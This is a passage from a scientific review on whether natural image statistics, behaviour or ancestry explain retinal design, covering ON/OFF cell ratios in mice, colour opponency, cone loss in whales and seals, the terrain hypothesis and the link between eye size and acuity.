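Dacey and Petersen (1992) found that in humans, the branches of ON midget and parasol cells spread 30 to 50 percent wider than those of their OFF counterparts. If ON and OFF cells cover the retina equally well, the number of cells needed falls with the square of their width, so there should be about 1.7 to 2.3 OFF cells for every ON cell.

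The excess of darkness does not depend on particular objects in the scene. *Dark/bright asymmetries arise from global statistical image properties* reports that images of random noise lack the asymmetry, but that many of the asymmetries appear when the noise shares a few overall properties with natural images. *Predicting Cortical Dark/Bright Asymmetries from Natural Image Statistics and Early Visual Transforms* found broadly similar results in a second set of photographs. Grassland and woodland, or the homes of two different mice, could therefore share the excess even if they contain different objects.

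### Why only one of the two rodents has an OFF-rich code

This makes the difference between striped and laboratory mice puzzling. If both species see scenes with more dark contrast than bright, both should have an OFF-rich code, but the most common thalamic response in the laboratory mouse is sustained ON. Rekauzke and Jancke (2016) contrast rodents with species in which dark signals dominate the visual pathway. But the striped mouse is also a rodent, so being a rodent can't fully explain the difference, and neither can an excess of dark contrast that both species see.

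Another mismatch is that the theory predicts more OFF cells, but the response that became most common in the striped mouse's thalamus was ON-OFF. A cell that responds to both brightening and dimming doesn't favour dark contrast as the theory requires.

The two species might not share the excess. The analysis of photographs measured contrast with filters whose centres had a standard deviation of at most about a quarter of a degree. The receptive fields in the laboratory mouse's thalamus are more than 5 degrees across, and the excess may not exist at that scale.

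Light level could change which contrasts are useful, because photon noise hides more of them at night. Suppose that by day a patch of retina receives an average of 10,000 photons while a cell adds up its input. A spot 30 percent darker removes 3,000 of them, far more than the random variation of about 100. At night the same patch might receive one photon on average. A completely black spot would reduce the count to zero, but even without the spot, the count would be zero 37 percent of the time. A spot ten times brighter than average would deliver about ten photons, and chance alone would produce ten or more only about once in nine million tries.

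In very dim light, common dark contrasts carry little information, but an animal can still detect rare bright ones. Pooling photons over a larger area collects more of them but loses small dark spots. This would favour ON cells at night even if the scene's contrasts stayed the same. It also fits Allen and colleagues' suggestion that the striped mouse may gain more from detecting shadows than from the high sensitivity that researchers attribute to ON pathways.

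**Noise inside the retina** may matter too. In *Scene statistics and noise determine the relative arrangement of receptive field mosaics*, Jun, Field and Pearson (2021) trained a model retina of 100 cells to carry as much information as possible about patches of natural images, with each cell's average firing rate fixed. When the cells' output had little noise, the best arrangement placed ON and OFF cells at nearly the same points. As noise increased, the best arrangement suddenly switched to one with ON cells in the gaps between OFF cells. The switch happened at lower noise for images with more extreme brightness or contrast.

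The same scenes can therefore favour different retinas when the noise differs. But Jun and colleagues studied where the cells should be, not how many of each kind there should be. In the smaller model they used to explore most noise levels, they fixed the numbers at seven ON and seven OFF cells. Testing whether noise explains the difference between the two rodents would require a similar calculation that uses the noise levels of day and night and lets the numbers vary.

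**Predators** are the proposed behavioural explanation. A hawk overhead is a dark shape that grows against a bright sky, and Allen and colleagues suggest that a stronger OFF pathway could help a day-active animal detect it. But laboratory mice also flee reliably from an expanding dark shape, so an animal evidently doesn't need an OFF-rich retina to escape from hawks. Virgili and Marre describe at least two mouse ganglion cell types, W3 and the OFF transient alpha cell, as involved in this response, and disrupting the alpha cells alters it. The alpha cells also have other functions, such as signalling when an image recurs after an eye movement.

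In the striped mouse, most OFF and ON-OFF ganglion cell types became more common, including all four ON-OFF types that signal the direction of motion. Such a broad change is also hard to explain by predators alone. If detecting hawks were the main benefit, the cells that respond to looming shapes should have increased most.

The OFF cells might have increased for reasons largely unrelated to darkness. Allen and colleagues note that OFF bipolar cells respond faster than ON bipolar cells. The two bipolar types that expanded most also have small fields and brief responses, which suit them to providing input to nonlinear ganglion cells. On this account, natural selection favoured speed and fine detail, and the extra OFF responses were a side effect.

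Light level seems the most promising of these explanations, because it predicts a broad change and accounts for both the laboratory mouse and the striped mouse. But the photon calculation is only a sketch, and it doesn't explain why ON-OFF cells gained so much.

### A test that could separate the explanations

Comparing more day-active species with their nocturnal relatives would help distinguish the explanations only if light level and predators varied independently. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the share of OFF cells.

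| Way of life | If light level decides | If aerial predators decide |
|---|---|---|
| Day-active, many aerial predators | High | High |
| Day-active, few aerial predators | High | Low |
| Nocturnal, many aerial predators | Low | High |
| Nocturnal, few aerial predators | Low | Low |

The two middle rows are the informative ones. Good cases would be a day-active rodent on an island without birds of prey and a nocturnal rodent that owls hunt heavily. The comparison would need several pairs from separate branches of the family, since a single pair could differ for unrelated reasons.

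Testing the account based on noise also requires measurements of the scenes each species sees. Researchers could film at each species' eye height during its active hours, with a camera matched to its photoreceptors like the one Abballe and Asari built for mice, and record absolute photon counts as well as contrasts. They could then add each retina's measured noise, fix the total number of cells, and calculate the best share of OFF cells before counting the real ones. If the calculated share were high for the striped mouse and low for the laboratory mouse, input statistics and noise would be enough to explain the direction of the difference. If it were the same for both, the explanation would have to come from how the animals use their eyes or from what they inherited.

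## Do colour channels follow the light or the receptors?

Colour vision tests the role of input statistics more fully than the mix of ON and OFF cells does. Researchers have measured the spectra of natural light, calculated the channels that would encode them efficiently, and compared those channels with recordings from eyes. But the neurons that process colour receive signals from cones, so their input depends on the animal's receptors as well as the light in its habitat.

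### Why cone signals are correlated

The signals of different cone types tend to rise and fall together because each cone responds to a broad band of wavelengths, so much of the light that excites one type also excites another. Natural spectra are also smooth, so a leaf that reflects a lot of light at 530 nanometres usually reflects a lot at 560. Shadows add to the correlation by dimming all wavelengths at once.

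Lee, Wachtler and Sejnowski (2002), in *Color opponency is an efficient representation of spectral properties in natural scenes*, tried to separate the effects of natural light from those of overlapping cone sensitivities. They calculated low-redundancy codes for natural scenes, first with human cone sensitivities and then with imaginary cones whose sensitivities did not overlap. Opponent channels emerged in both cases, so natural light produces some of the correlation between cone signals even without overlap.

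Sending two nearly identical signals would waste capacity in the optic nerve. Buchsbaum and Gottschalk (1983) calculated how to combine the signals of the three human cone types into three uncorrelated channels. One channel adds the cones together and responds to brightness. The other two subtract some cones from others, and they resemble the opponent channels that researchers had inferred from experiments on human perception.

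With only two cone types, the calculation is short. Let R and G be the signals of a red and a green cone, measured from their averages. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is r. The two new channels are

- the sum, (G + R)/√2, with variance 1 + r
- the difference, (G − R)/√2, with variance 1 − r.

The sum G + R and the difference G − R are uncorrelated because the average of their product, (G + R)(G − R), is the average of G² minus the average of R², and these two averages are equal. In their example of two neighbouring photoreceptors, Ocko and colleagues used the same sum and difference for position instead of colour.

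If each cone has independent noise with a variance of 0.05, each channel also has a noise variance of 0.05, but the channels' signals differ greatly in strength.

| | r = 0.95 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio of the sum | 39 | 32 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio of the difference | 1 | 8 |
| Information in the sum (bits) | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Information in the difference (bits) | 0.5 | 1.6 |

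The last two rows assume normally distributed signals, for which a channel carries ½ log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio) bits. When r is 0.95, half the power in the difference channel is noise, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 1. Averaging over eight pairs of cones that receive the same colour would raise the ratio to 8, but the channel would lose fine detail.

### Goldfish and primates

Goldfish have double-opponent cells. Red light in the centre of the receptive field might excite such a cell and green light inhibit it, while light in the surround has the opposite effects. The cell responds well to a red spot on a green background and poorly to uniform red light. Primates have mostly single-opponent cells, with one cone type in the centre and another in the surround. These cells respond to large areas of one colour and to small spots of white light.

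Atick, Li and Redlich (1992), in *Understanding Retinal Color Coding from First Principles*, attributed this contrast to differences in how strongly the cone signals are correlated. Atick's review of the same year sets the correlation (r) at 0.2 for goldfish and 0.85 for primates. The sum channel then has 1.5 times the signal power of the difference channel in goldfish, and about 12 times in primates.

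In the goldfish, the signal in both channels is well above the noise, so both should have the band-pass filter that suits a strong signal, with a centre and an opposing surround. A difference channel with this filter is double-opponent.

In the primate, the difference channel is much weaker, so its best filter is low-pass. If it had its own fibres in the optic nerve, they would carry little information, and the nerve would add more noise. Atick therefore proposes that each fibre carries an equal mixture of the two channels. For coarse patterns, the difference dominates the mixture, so the cell subtracts one cone type from the other. For fine patterns, only the sum remains, so the cell adds the two types. Such a cell has roughly a red centre and a green surround, or the reverse.

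The theory also fits some measurements of human vision, at least qualitatively. People are most sensitive to brightness gratings of medium fineness, but their sensitivity to red-green gratings stays high for coarse gratings and falls as the gratings get finer.

In the calculation, the immediate cause of the species difference is the overlap of the cones. Atick gave both animals the same light level, noise and optical blur, and changed only r. Its values reflect the distance between the peaks of the red and green cones, which is about 30 nanometres in a macaque and 90 in a goldfish.

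In a footnote, Atick attributes the overlap to the habitat. The argument is that most of the useful information in a forest lies in a narrow band around 550 nanometres, so primates benefit from having two cone types close together there. For shallow-water fish, Atick proposes that cones near the infrared pick up light that travels further under water. This is doubtful, because water itself absorbs red light more strongly than green. A more common explanation is that dissolved plant matter in many rivers and ponds absorbs the blue end of the spectrum, leaving relatively more red.

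Another possible explanation for the primate's cells is ancestry. According to *Spectral inference reveals principal cone-integration rules of the zebrafish inner retina*, the red and green cones of primates come from a fairly recent duplication of one opsin gene, and no known mechanism would let downstream retinal cells connect to one type and avoid the other. Near the fovea, a midget cell's centre receives input from a single cone. If its surround collects from whatever cones are nearby, the cell will be single-opponent even without selection for efficient colour coding. The receptive fields alone can't show which explanation is right.

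But the calculation does show that the code can't be predicted from the light in a habitat alone. Two animals could live side by side and need different colour channels because their opsins differ. Receptors help determine the statistics of the signals that later cells receive, much as a camera's colour filters affect the statistics of the images used to train a network.

### Zebrafish cones and natural spectra

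*Ancestral circuits for vertebrate color vision emerge at the first retinal synapse* (Yoshimatsu, Bartel and colleagues, 2021) compared the zebrafish colour code with the light in the fish's habitat. Zebrafish have red, green, blue and ultraviolet cones. The researchers placed a fluorescent calcium sensor in the cones' output terminals, flashed lights of different wavelengths at living larvae, and obtained usable recordings from about 1,200 cones.

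Red and ultraviolet cones were essentially non-opponent, while green and blue cones were strongly opponent, with responses that changed sign at 523 and 483 nanometres respectively. When a drug blocked the cones' signals to the horizontal cells, the opponency disappeared and each cone's response matched the absorption spectrum of its own opsin. Horizontal cells therefore subtract the cone signals from one another at the first connection in the retina.

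Yoshimatsu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to 30,000 spectra from 30 underwater scenes in northern India. The first component is the pattern across wavelengths that accounts for the most variation among the spectra, the second is the pattern that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The first three components accounted for 97 percent of the variation. The table shows which component each signal matched best.

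| Signal | Best-matching component | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Red cones | First (brightness) | Over 0.99 |
| Green cones | Second (main colour contrast) | 0.99 |
| Blue cones | Second | 0.94 |
| Green cones compared with blue | Third (further colour contrast) | 0.95 |
| Ultraviolet cones | First | 0.80 |

The red and green cones alone captured at least 91 percent of the variation. They split it into one signal for brightness and another for colour, much as in the two-cone calculation.

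The separation is less clean within a single scene. The green cones' correlation with brightness averaged −0.15 but ranged from about −0.88 to 0.88 across scenes, so their signal is nearly uncorrelated with brightness across the habitat as a whole but often correlated with it in individual scenes.

The general shape of these channels is also only weak evidence that they fit this habitat. In almost any collection of smooth spectra, the first component has the same sign at every wavelength, the second changes sign once and the third changes sign twice. The wavelengths where the signs change are more informative.

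Fruit flies are a useful comparison because their eyes evolved separately from those of vertebrates. Yoshimatsu and colleagues compared published recordings from four types of fly photoreceptor with spectra from fields and forests. One type closely matched the first component of these spectra (a correlation above 0.99) and another matched the second (0.93). Light on land contains relatively more short wavelengths than light under water, and the flies' channels lie at shorter wavelengths than the zebrafish's. We would expect this shift if colour channels follow the statistics of the light, although the land data came from only four scenes.

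Zebrafish blue cones don't fit this explanation, because they would encode the light more efficiently if they matched the third component. The researchers tried to produce this match by adjusting a model of the horizontal cells, but they failed, and the green cones' match with the second component got worse. The inherited opsins and wiring may therefore limit what the first connection can do, leaving the brain to obtain the third channel from later comparisons.

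The ultraviolet cones suggest that behaviour helps shape colour channels. Zebrafish larvae eat microorganisms that look bright in ultraviolet light. This prey is so small and rare that it would hardly affect the statistics of whole scenes, yet ultraviolet signals dominate the part of the retina that larvae use for hunting. Baden, a senior member of the zebrafish team, proposes that fish in general feed different receptor types into distinct behaviours. Efficient coding could still explain how the other cones divide up the remaining light.

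The zebrafish data also cast doubt on Atick's account of the goldfish. Without input from horizontal cells, the zebrafish's four cone types would produce extremely similar images of a natural scene. The main red and green opsins of zebrafish larvae absorb best at 548 and 467 nanometres, and this gap of 81 nanometres is close to the goldfish's 90. The correlation between goldfish cones in natural light is therefore probably much higher than 0.2.

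Double-opponent cells could still be efficient if the noise were low enough. In the two-cone example, reducing the noise variance from 0.05 to about 0.006 raises the difference channel's signal-to-noise ratio to 8 even when r is 0.95. Testing this would require measuring both the correlation and the noise in goldfish cones.

### Would other opsins work better?

If receptors affect the statistics, natural selection could improve the code by changing the opsins as well as the wiring. Ramirez and Dickman (2022), in *Data-Driven Models of Efficient Chromatic Coding in the Outer Retina*, modelled red, green and blue cones with feedback from horizontal cells. They shifted each cone's sensitivity peak in small steps between 350 and 650 nanometres. For each combination of peaks, they adjusted the connections to match the first three components of the zebrafish's natural light as closely as possible.

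The best combination improved on the zebrafish's own opsins by only about 13 percent. Ramirez and Dickman conclude that the zebrafish retina is adapted to encode the fish's habitat efficiently.

The 13 percent figure measures only how closely the model's channels match the three components, not information or how well a fish can find food. The model left out the ultraviolet cones and kept the shape of each sensitivity curve fixed. Matching the third component required a second layer of inhibition, beyond the first connection.

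The small room for improvement is also hard to interpret without knowing how well other sets of opsins perform. If most sets came within 20 percent of the optimum once the wiring had adjusted, the zebrafish's result would be unremarkable. The choice of cones did matter in simpler versions of the model with two cone types. Red and green cones matched the first two components well, red and blue cones matched only the first, and green and blue cones matched neither. Repeating the full search with spectra from land would show whether the zebrafish's opsins are better suited to its own habitat than to land.

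The model also suggests a constraint on cone wiring that does not depend on the light. With inhibitory feedback alone, the network always settled on one response to a given colour, but strong excitatory links between cones could produce two stable responses, depending on the network's earlier state. This may explain why zebrafish cones have little or no direct excitation between types.

### Why primates have red and green cones

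Primate colour vision is harder for efficient coding to explain, because the red and green cones respond to such similar wavelengths that the difference between their responses carries little of the variation in natural light. The behavioural explanation is that this difference helps primates find food among leaves.

Researchers tested this in Kibale Forest, Uganda, by measuring the light from leaves and fruit that six primate species encounter. For each of 6,670 possible pairs of pigments, they calculated how well food would stand out in the red-green channel. The signal was the difference between the food and the average mature leaf, and the noise combined the variation among leaves with the random arrival of photons.

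For the fruit that blue monkeys eat, the pigments with the highest possible signal-to-noise ratio absorbed most at 524 and 564 nanometres. The monkey's own pigments, at 531 and 561, achieved 98 percent of that ratio. For the young leaves that the six species eat, the species' own pigments achieved 83 to 93 percent of the best possible ratio.

The primate's pigments work well because mature leaves vary greatly in brightness but hardly at all in the balance between red and green cone signals. In the two-cone example, suppose that leaves produce cone signals with r = 0.95, and that a fruit raises the red signal by 1 and leaves the green signal unchanged. The fruit then shifts both the sum and the difference by about 0.71. Including noise, the standard deviation among leaves is 1.41 for the sum and 0.32 for the difference, so the fruit shifts the sum by half a standard deviation and the difference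 by more than two.

A code that maximised information about the whole scene would give the difference channel low priority, because the channel varies so little. But the channel is useful to an animal looking for fruit because it varies little among leaves. Primate trichromacy therefore fits the animal's behavioural needs better than it fits the simplest form of efficient coding.

A reasonable defence of the input-statistics view is that the best pair of pigments was similar for ripe fruit, unripe fruit and young leaves, even though these foods have different colours. The spectra of mature leaves, a regularity of the habitat, seem to determine much of which pair is best. The behavioural goal is then quite general, which is to detect anything that is not a mature leaf.

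It is hard to tell which food mattered most in the evolution of primate trichromacy. *Ecological importance of trichromatic vision to primates* (2001) reports that four trichromatic primate species in Kibale Forest choose leaves that differ from mature foliage only in the red-green channel, while fruit also tends to differ in brightness or in the blue-yellow channel. This suggests that young leaves, which become important when fruit is scarce, may have helped maintain trichromacy.

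Ancestry limits which cone pigments primates can evolve. Jacobs (2008) explains that primates can draw their cone pigments from only two of the opsin gene families, so a third cone type had to come from a copy of an existing gene. But ancestry does not fully explain which wavelengths the pigments are most sensitive to. Howler monkeys in the Americas evolved the same uniform three-cone vision separately from the monkeys and apes of Africa and Asia, and their pigments peak at nearly the same wavelengths. A shared starting gene makes this convergence easier, but similar demands in the forest probably contributed.

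A physical limit might explain the remaining mismatch. In the Kibale calculations, the best pigments were 36 to 58 nanometres apart, while the monkeys' real ones are 30 nanometres apart. Red and green cones also supply the signals for fine detail, and if their sensitivities differed more, colour differences in a scene would interfere more with the pattern of light and dark. Natural selection may therefore have favoured sharper sight over slightly better colour vision.

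### Twelve receptor types in mantis shrimp

Mantis shrimp have up to 12 types of colour receptor, far more than efficient coding seems to require. Three channels captured 97 percent of the colour variation in the zebrafish's habitat, so even if coral reefs are more colourful, most of the channels in a 12-channel system would add very little.

Extra receptors could still be useful if the animal compared neighbouring types to distinguish very similar colours. *A Different Form of Color Vision in Mantis Shrimp* (Thoen et al., 2014) tested this by training mantis shrimp to choose a particular colour for food. The shrimp failed when the colours' wavelengths were less than about 12 to 25 nanometres apart. People, with three cone types, can distinguish wavelengths only a few nanometres apart in much of the spectrum.

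Thoen and colleagues propose that mantis shrimp recognise a colour from the pattern of activity across the 12 receptors, with little or no subtraction between them. This would identify colours coarsely but quickly, with little computation, which could suit a fast-striking animal with a small brain.

On this account, mantis shrimp are evidence that behaviour and physical limits shape colour channels more than the removal of redundancy does. A defender of efficient coding could reply that a redundant set of receptors may use fewer resources overall, if extra receptors need few resources and the neurons that compare them need many. That reply is plausible, but it needs measurements of both to become a prediction. Ancestry could also contribute, since the receptors sit in specialised rows of the compound eye that closely related species share. The behavioural results do not rule out opponent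 processing deeper in the nervous system, where the animal might use it for something other than choosing between similar wavelengths.

### Lost blue cones in whales and seals

Ancestry can explain why dolphins have fewer cone types than fish, but mammals that moved into the sea also lost a cone type that their relatives on land still have. In *For whales and seals the ocean is not blue*, Peichl and colleagues (2001) used antibodies to look for cone opsins in seven species of toothed whale and five of seal and sea lion. They found no short-wavelength cones in any species. Land and river relatives, including the wolf, the ferret, the river otter and the pygmy hippopotamus, had both of the usual mammalian cone types.

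Whales and seals descend from different groups of land mammals, so they probably lost the cones independently. This suggests that something about life in the sea caused the loss.

The light explains part of the loss. Deep, clear water transmits only a narrow band of wavelengths, so two cone types would receive almost the same signal, and dim light would increase the relative noise. In the two-cone example with r = 0.95, quadrupling the noise reduces the difference channel's signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 0.25, and its information to about 0.16 bits. An efficient retina could do without one cone type under these conditions.

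But clear ocean water is blue, so input statistics would seem to favour keeping the short-wavelength cones and losing the others. Peichl and colleagues discuss the possibility that the ancestors of whales and seals lost their short-wavelength cones earlier, while they lived near the coast. Coastal water often contains dissolved organic matter and algae that absorb blue light, so these cones would have been less useful there. Once mutations had disabled the opsin gene, descendants that moved into the open ocean were unlikely to regain it.

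This explanation combines past input statistics with ancestry. It is hard to test because nobody can measure the light in those ancient habitats, and researchers who choose a past habitat after seeing the result can explain almost any mismatch. Mutations in the opsin genes of living species can help date the losses, and researchers could then compare those dates with fossil evidence of where the animals lived.

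The loss of short-wavelength cones may be consistent with efficient coding for another reason. These cones are usually a small minority in mammals, and the other type supplies most of the detail in daylight, so losing the rarer type would reduce acuity less, even in blue water. The surviving receptors have also shifted towards shorter wavelengths, as expected in that light. The bottlenose dolphin's remaining cone pigment absorbs best at about 524 nanometres, a shorter wavelength than in land relatives such as cattle.

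## Does the landscape predict where an eye sees most sharply?

In most vertebrates, ganglion cells are much denser in one part of the retina than elsewhere, and the animal sees the finest detail in the direction that part faces. The shape of the dense region differs between species. Landscapes also have shapes, most obviously the flat line of the horizon, so a biologist can use an animal's habitat to predict the layout of its eye before examining it.

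### Streaks, areas and foveae

*A Novel Method for Comparative Analysis of Retinal Specialization Traits* (Moore, Kamilar and colleagues, 2012) describes three common retinal layouts. A horizontal streak is a band of densely packed cells that runs across the retina. An area, or area centralis, is a round region where cell density rises towards the middle. A fovea is a small pit that pushes ganglion cells aside into a dense ring around it.

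Humans have a fovea, and their ganglion cell density ranges from 200 per square millimetre near the edge of the retina to 38,000 towards the centre (Kopania and Clark, 2025, *Mammalian retinal specializations for high acuity vision*). *Seeing Picasso* reports that a reef triggerfish has a complete streak, a dense band of cells that peaks at 38,643 per square millimetre, with no dense region outside it. The tree shrew, a small squirrel-like mammal, has a round area with about 20,000 cells per square millimetre, but *DeBruyn and Casagrande manuscripts on tree shrew retinal ganglion cells* describes a streak in its retina.

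Mixed layouts like the tree shrew's are common, so sorting species by layout is imprecise. Moore and colleagues used published maps from 88 vertebrates to test whether a few measurements, such as the peak density, its position and how steeply density falls around it, could identify the layout. The measurements identified it correctly for about 80 percent of species. A map of all ganglion cells together can also hide differences between cell types. Duda, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial distribution and functional integration of displaced retinal ganglion cells*, note that the sustained ON alpha cells of mice follow a gradient opposite to the overall one.

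### The terrain hypothesis

In his terrain hypothesis, Hughes (1977) proposed that the region of sharpest vision should be a streak aligned with the horizon in animals of open country and a round area in animals of enclosed habitats.

The geometry of flat ground makes it plausible that the landscape predicts where an eye sees most sharply. For an eye 1 metre above a plain, all ground more than 20 metres away lies within 3 degrees of the horizon. Distant objects also form small images, so fine sampling helps most in a strip around the horizon, in every compass direction. In a forest, trunks and leaves block the long view, and something important could appear at almost any height.

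But a streak uses a lot of cells. The cells that cover a band 180 degrees long and 10 degrees high would be about 23 times denser if they were packed into a disc 10 degrees wide. Acuity grows with the square root of density, so the animal would see detail nearly five times finer, though only in one direction at a time. *Does retinal configuration make the head and eyes of foveate birds move?* proposes that birds with a smaller sharp region depend more on head and eye movements for this reason.

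The hypothesis overlaps with two of the explanations compared here. *Spatial biases in visual feature representation of mouse dorsal lateral geniculate nucleus* describes it both as an adaptation to the image statistics of an animal's surroundings and as a way for grazing animals to watch the horizon for predators. A streak in a grassland antelope would fit either explanation.

### Tests in mammals

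Kopania and Clark tested the hypothesis on 82 species of placental mammal and corrected for shared ancestry. They fitted two models to the mammalian family tree. The first let the rates at which lineages gained and lost a streak depend on their way of life, and the second did not. If the first model fits much better, the two traits probably evolved together. That better fit is stronger evidence than a correlation that one large family of grazers could produce alone.

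| Retinal layout | Way of life | p-value, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| Streak, alone or with another layout | Feeds on the ground | 0.003 |
| Streak, alone or with another layout | Lives in grassland, savannah, desert or tundra | 0.056 |
| Streak only | Plant-eater under 100 kg that feeds on the ground | 0.049 |
| Area, alone or with another layout | Predator | 0.185 |
| Area, alone or with another layout | Predator that feeds in trees or the sea | 0.096 |

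The most direct test of the landscape, in the second row, narrowly missed significance. The clearest result came from ground feeding, which Kopania and Clark used as a stand-in for a view dominated by the horizon. Ground feeding is an imperfect stand-in because many mammals feed on forest floors, including the collared peccary, a pig-like animal found throughout the Amazon rainforest. *Ganglion cells and displaced amacrine cells density in the retina* reports a streak in the peccary, with a peak of 6,767 cells per square millimetre.

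Perhaps life on the ground favours a streak even without a wide view. For an eye 2 centimetres up, everything on level ground beyond 40 centimetres lies within 3 degrees of the horizon, so a small animal can see something like a horizon between tree trunks. A simpler explanation for the peccary's streak is that peccaries are related to wild pigs, which have a similar layout. The gap between 0.003 and 0.056 is not in itself good evidence that ground feeding matters more than open country.

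Some of these results are fragile. The link with ground feeding was no longer significant for species that have only a streak, and the link with small plant-eaters disappeared when Kopania and Clark counted only strict plant-eaters.

Kangaroos allow a comparison between closer relatives. *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* lists plains kangaroos among the animals with a streak and tree kangaroos among those with a dense central region. The terrain hypothesis predicts this difference, and common ancestry cannot explain it. But the paper also lists tree kangaroos among the species with forward-facing eyes, so the difference could be due to the direction of their eyes rather than the terrain.

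Eye direction does seem to matter. Kopania and Clark found that, among 33 placental mammals, species with only a streak had more side-facing eyes than species with only an area or fovea. In another comparison of 26 species, the more an animal's eyes faced sideways, the closer its sharpest spot lay to the temple side of the retina. Light from in front of the animal lands on that side, so the shift keeps its sharpest vision pointing roughly forwards.

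The direction of the eye sockets, by contrast, had no detectable link with diet, daily rhythm or feeding place after Kopania and Clark corrected for ancestry. Giant pandas eat plants but have the forward-facing eyes of other carnivores, and the grasshopper mouse hunts large insects with the side-facing eyes of a rodent. Skulls seem to change slowly, with the retina adapting to the skull the animal inherited.

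### Birds, fish, reptiles and flies

Some birds are clear exceptions. *Testing the Terrain Hypothesis* (Fernández-Juricic, Moore and colleagues, 2011) found that the Canada goose, which lives in open habitats, has a slanted streak of sharp vision. *Oblique color vision in an open habitat bird* suggests that the slant could be useful because the streak covers either the horizon, or the sky and the ground at once, depending on how the goose holds its head. The eastern meadowlark, a North American grassland bird, has no streak. Its fovea points about 4 degrees above the horizon, which could help the bird track hawks.

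Among birds of prey, how a species feeds seems to affect the layout of its retina. Moore and colleagues cite work in which species that hunt had two foveae in each eye and species that eat carrion had one. Hunting is probably the more demanding visual task. However, this comparison covers only one group of birds and doesn't rule out ancestry as the cause of the difference.

*Sex differences in behavioural and anatomical estimates of visual acuity* summarises a pattern in fish that fits the hypothesis. Species that live among coral often have round areas, while species of open water or the sea floor often have streaks. The triggerfish seems to be an exception because it is a reef fish with a streak, but it searches for food on open, flat patches of the reef where it can see the line between sand and water. That explanation is reasonable, though it redefines the habitat after the fact. Another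 triggerfish has a very similar streak, so this may be a family trait. Neither of these fish studies compares many species while correcting for ancestry, so the evidence from fish is weaker than that from mammals.

In several groups of reptiles, the retina varies less than the habitat. *Retinal topography and microhabitat diversity in a group of dragon lizards* compared three species that shelter in burrows with three that shelter in rock crevices, and all six had both a fovea and a streak. *Exceptional Visual‐Opsin Coexpression and Phenotypic Diversity in Outer‐Retinal Photoreceptors of Caenophidian Snakes* found a streak of photoreceptors in 9 of 10 snake species. One of the best-defined streaks belonged to a parrot snake, which lives largely in trees. Inheritance may explain both results, though a lizard's shelter could also be a poor guide to what it sees when it leaves to feed.

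Desert fruit flies also fit the hypothesis only in part. They have a wider field of view than their relatives, the vinegar flies, as the hypothesis predicts for open country, but *Acuity and summation strategies differ in vinegar and desert fruit flies* found no streak in the structure of their eyes. Both flies are active in twilight, when the horizon is harder to see. A streak could also exist in how later neurons pool signals, which the surface of the eye would not reveal.

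### Eye size and the limit on acuity

The triggerfish's peak density is slightly higher than the human one, but *Seeing Picasso* estimates the fish's acuity at 6.8 cycles per degree, about a ninth of the human maximum. As with the anole, this is mainly because the eye is small.

To resolve a grating, an eye needs at least two receptors for each cycle, one for the light stripe and one for the dark. One degree of the scene covers a length of f × π/180 on the retina, where f is the focal length. If the receptors are a distance s apart, the limit in cycles per degree is

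acuity = (f × π/180) / 2s.

In an eye with a focal length of 16 millimetres, one degree of the scene covers 0.28 millimetres of retina. If the receptors are 0.01 millimetres apart, 28 of them span that distance, and the eye can resolve at most 14 cycles per degree. With the same spacing and a focal length of 4 millimetres, the limit is 3.5 cycles per degree. To match the larger eye, the smaller one would have to fit 16 times as many receptors into the same area, and each would receive less light. *Eye size and investment in frogs and toads correlate with adult habitat* explains that enlarging an eye without changing its proportions raises acuity and leaves its sensitivity to broad scenes the same.

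Where many receptors share a ganglion cell, s is the spacing of the ganglion cells. The triggerfish's figures then imply a focal length of about 4 millimetres. The human eye has a focal length of about 17 millimetres, which with the human peak ganglion cell density gives 29 cycles per degree. People can resolve about twice that because cones in the fovea do not pool their signals, so the spacing of the cones sets the limit there.

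Veilleux and Kirk (2014), in *Visual Acuity in Mammals*, compared eye size and acuity across 91 mammal species, correcting for ancestry. Across the whole sample, eye length explained about 50 percent of the variation in acuity. This figure is partly circular, because for 49 of the species they or earlier researchers had calculated acuity from the size of the eye. In the 42 species whose acuity came from behavioural tests, eye length explained about 35 percent of the variation, and acuity rose almost in proportion to eye length, as the formula predicts.

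Ecology added less. Veilleux and Kirk tested its effects in the behavioural data, excluding several groups with unusual vision, such as monkeys and apes. Whether a species is active by day or night explained another 3.8 percentage points in a sample of 34 species. Whether it hunts moving prey or eats plants explained another 5.2 in a sample of 17, with hunters seeing more sharply for their eye size. Running speed made no significant difference. These figures can't be added to the 35 percent, because eye length already explained more than 75 percent in the narrower samples. The figure for diet is also uncertain because it rests on only six hunters.

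Veilleux and Kirk noticed that the three non-primate mammals with the sharpest sight (giraffes, cheetahs and horses) usually live in the open, although their study did not test habitat. All three also have large eyes.

*Ecological and morphological correlates of visual acuity in birds* analysed 91 species, correcting for shared ancestry, and found that eye size explained 56 percent of the variation in acuity. The best-fitting model used eye size alone, and the second-best added whether a bird finds food from far away or close up. Acuity did not differ between open and cluttered habitats, but when it was adjusted for eye size relative to body size, birds of dense vegetation had lower acuity than birds of open habitats. That difference was barely statistically significant.

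In fish, clutter has the reverse effect, and species in more complex habitats have higher acuity. The bird study's explanation is that water blurs distant objects before the eye's own limits matter, whereas on land an animal with sharper eyes can spot a predator sooner in the open. If this is right, acuity seems to depend on the distance at which extra detail would still be visible and useful, so the amount of detail in a habitat does not predict acuity by itself.

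### A network that placed its own samples

A simulation can hold the scenes fixed and change what the viewer can do. Cheung, Weiss and Olshausen (2016), in *Emergence of foveal image sampling from learning to attend in visual scenes*, built a neural network that learned where to put its sampling points.

The human optic nerve carries about 300,000 distinct samples of the image, too few to cover the whole visual field at the finest spacing the lens can support. At that spacing, the samples would cover a patch only 5 degrees across. Spread evenly over the whole field, they would be a quarter of a degree apart, which is too coarse for reading even the largest letters on an eye chart.

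The network had 144 sampling points, each of which averaged the light over a small round patch. It had to name a handwritten digit placed at random in a larger image, among up to 20 fragments of other digits. It had four glimpses, and training penalised errors at each one, so it had to find the digit quickly. Training adjusted the position and width of each patch, much as evolution might rearrange a retina. After training, the layout was fixed, and the network could only shift it as a whole, as an eye movement shifts the retina. Another version could also zoom by enlarging or shrinking the whole layout, which no animal's eye can do.

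| What the network could do | Error, digits of one size | Error, digits of varied size | Layout it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a fixed, even grid | 11.8% | 31.9% | None |
| Move a layout it had learned | 5.1% | 24.4% | Dense centre, sparse edge |
| Move and zoom a layout it had learned | 4.0% | 24.1% | Nearly even |

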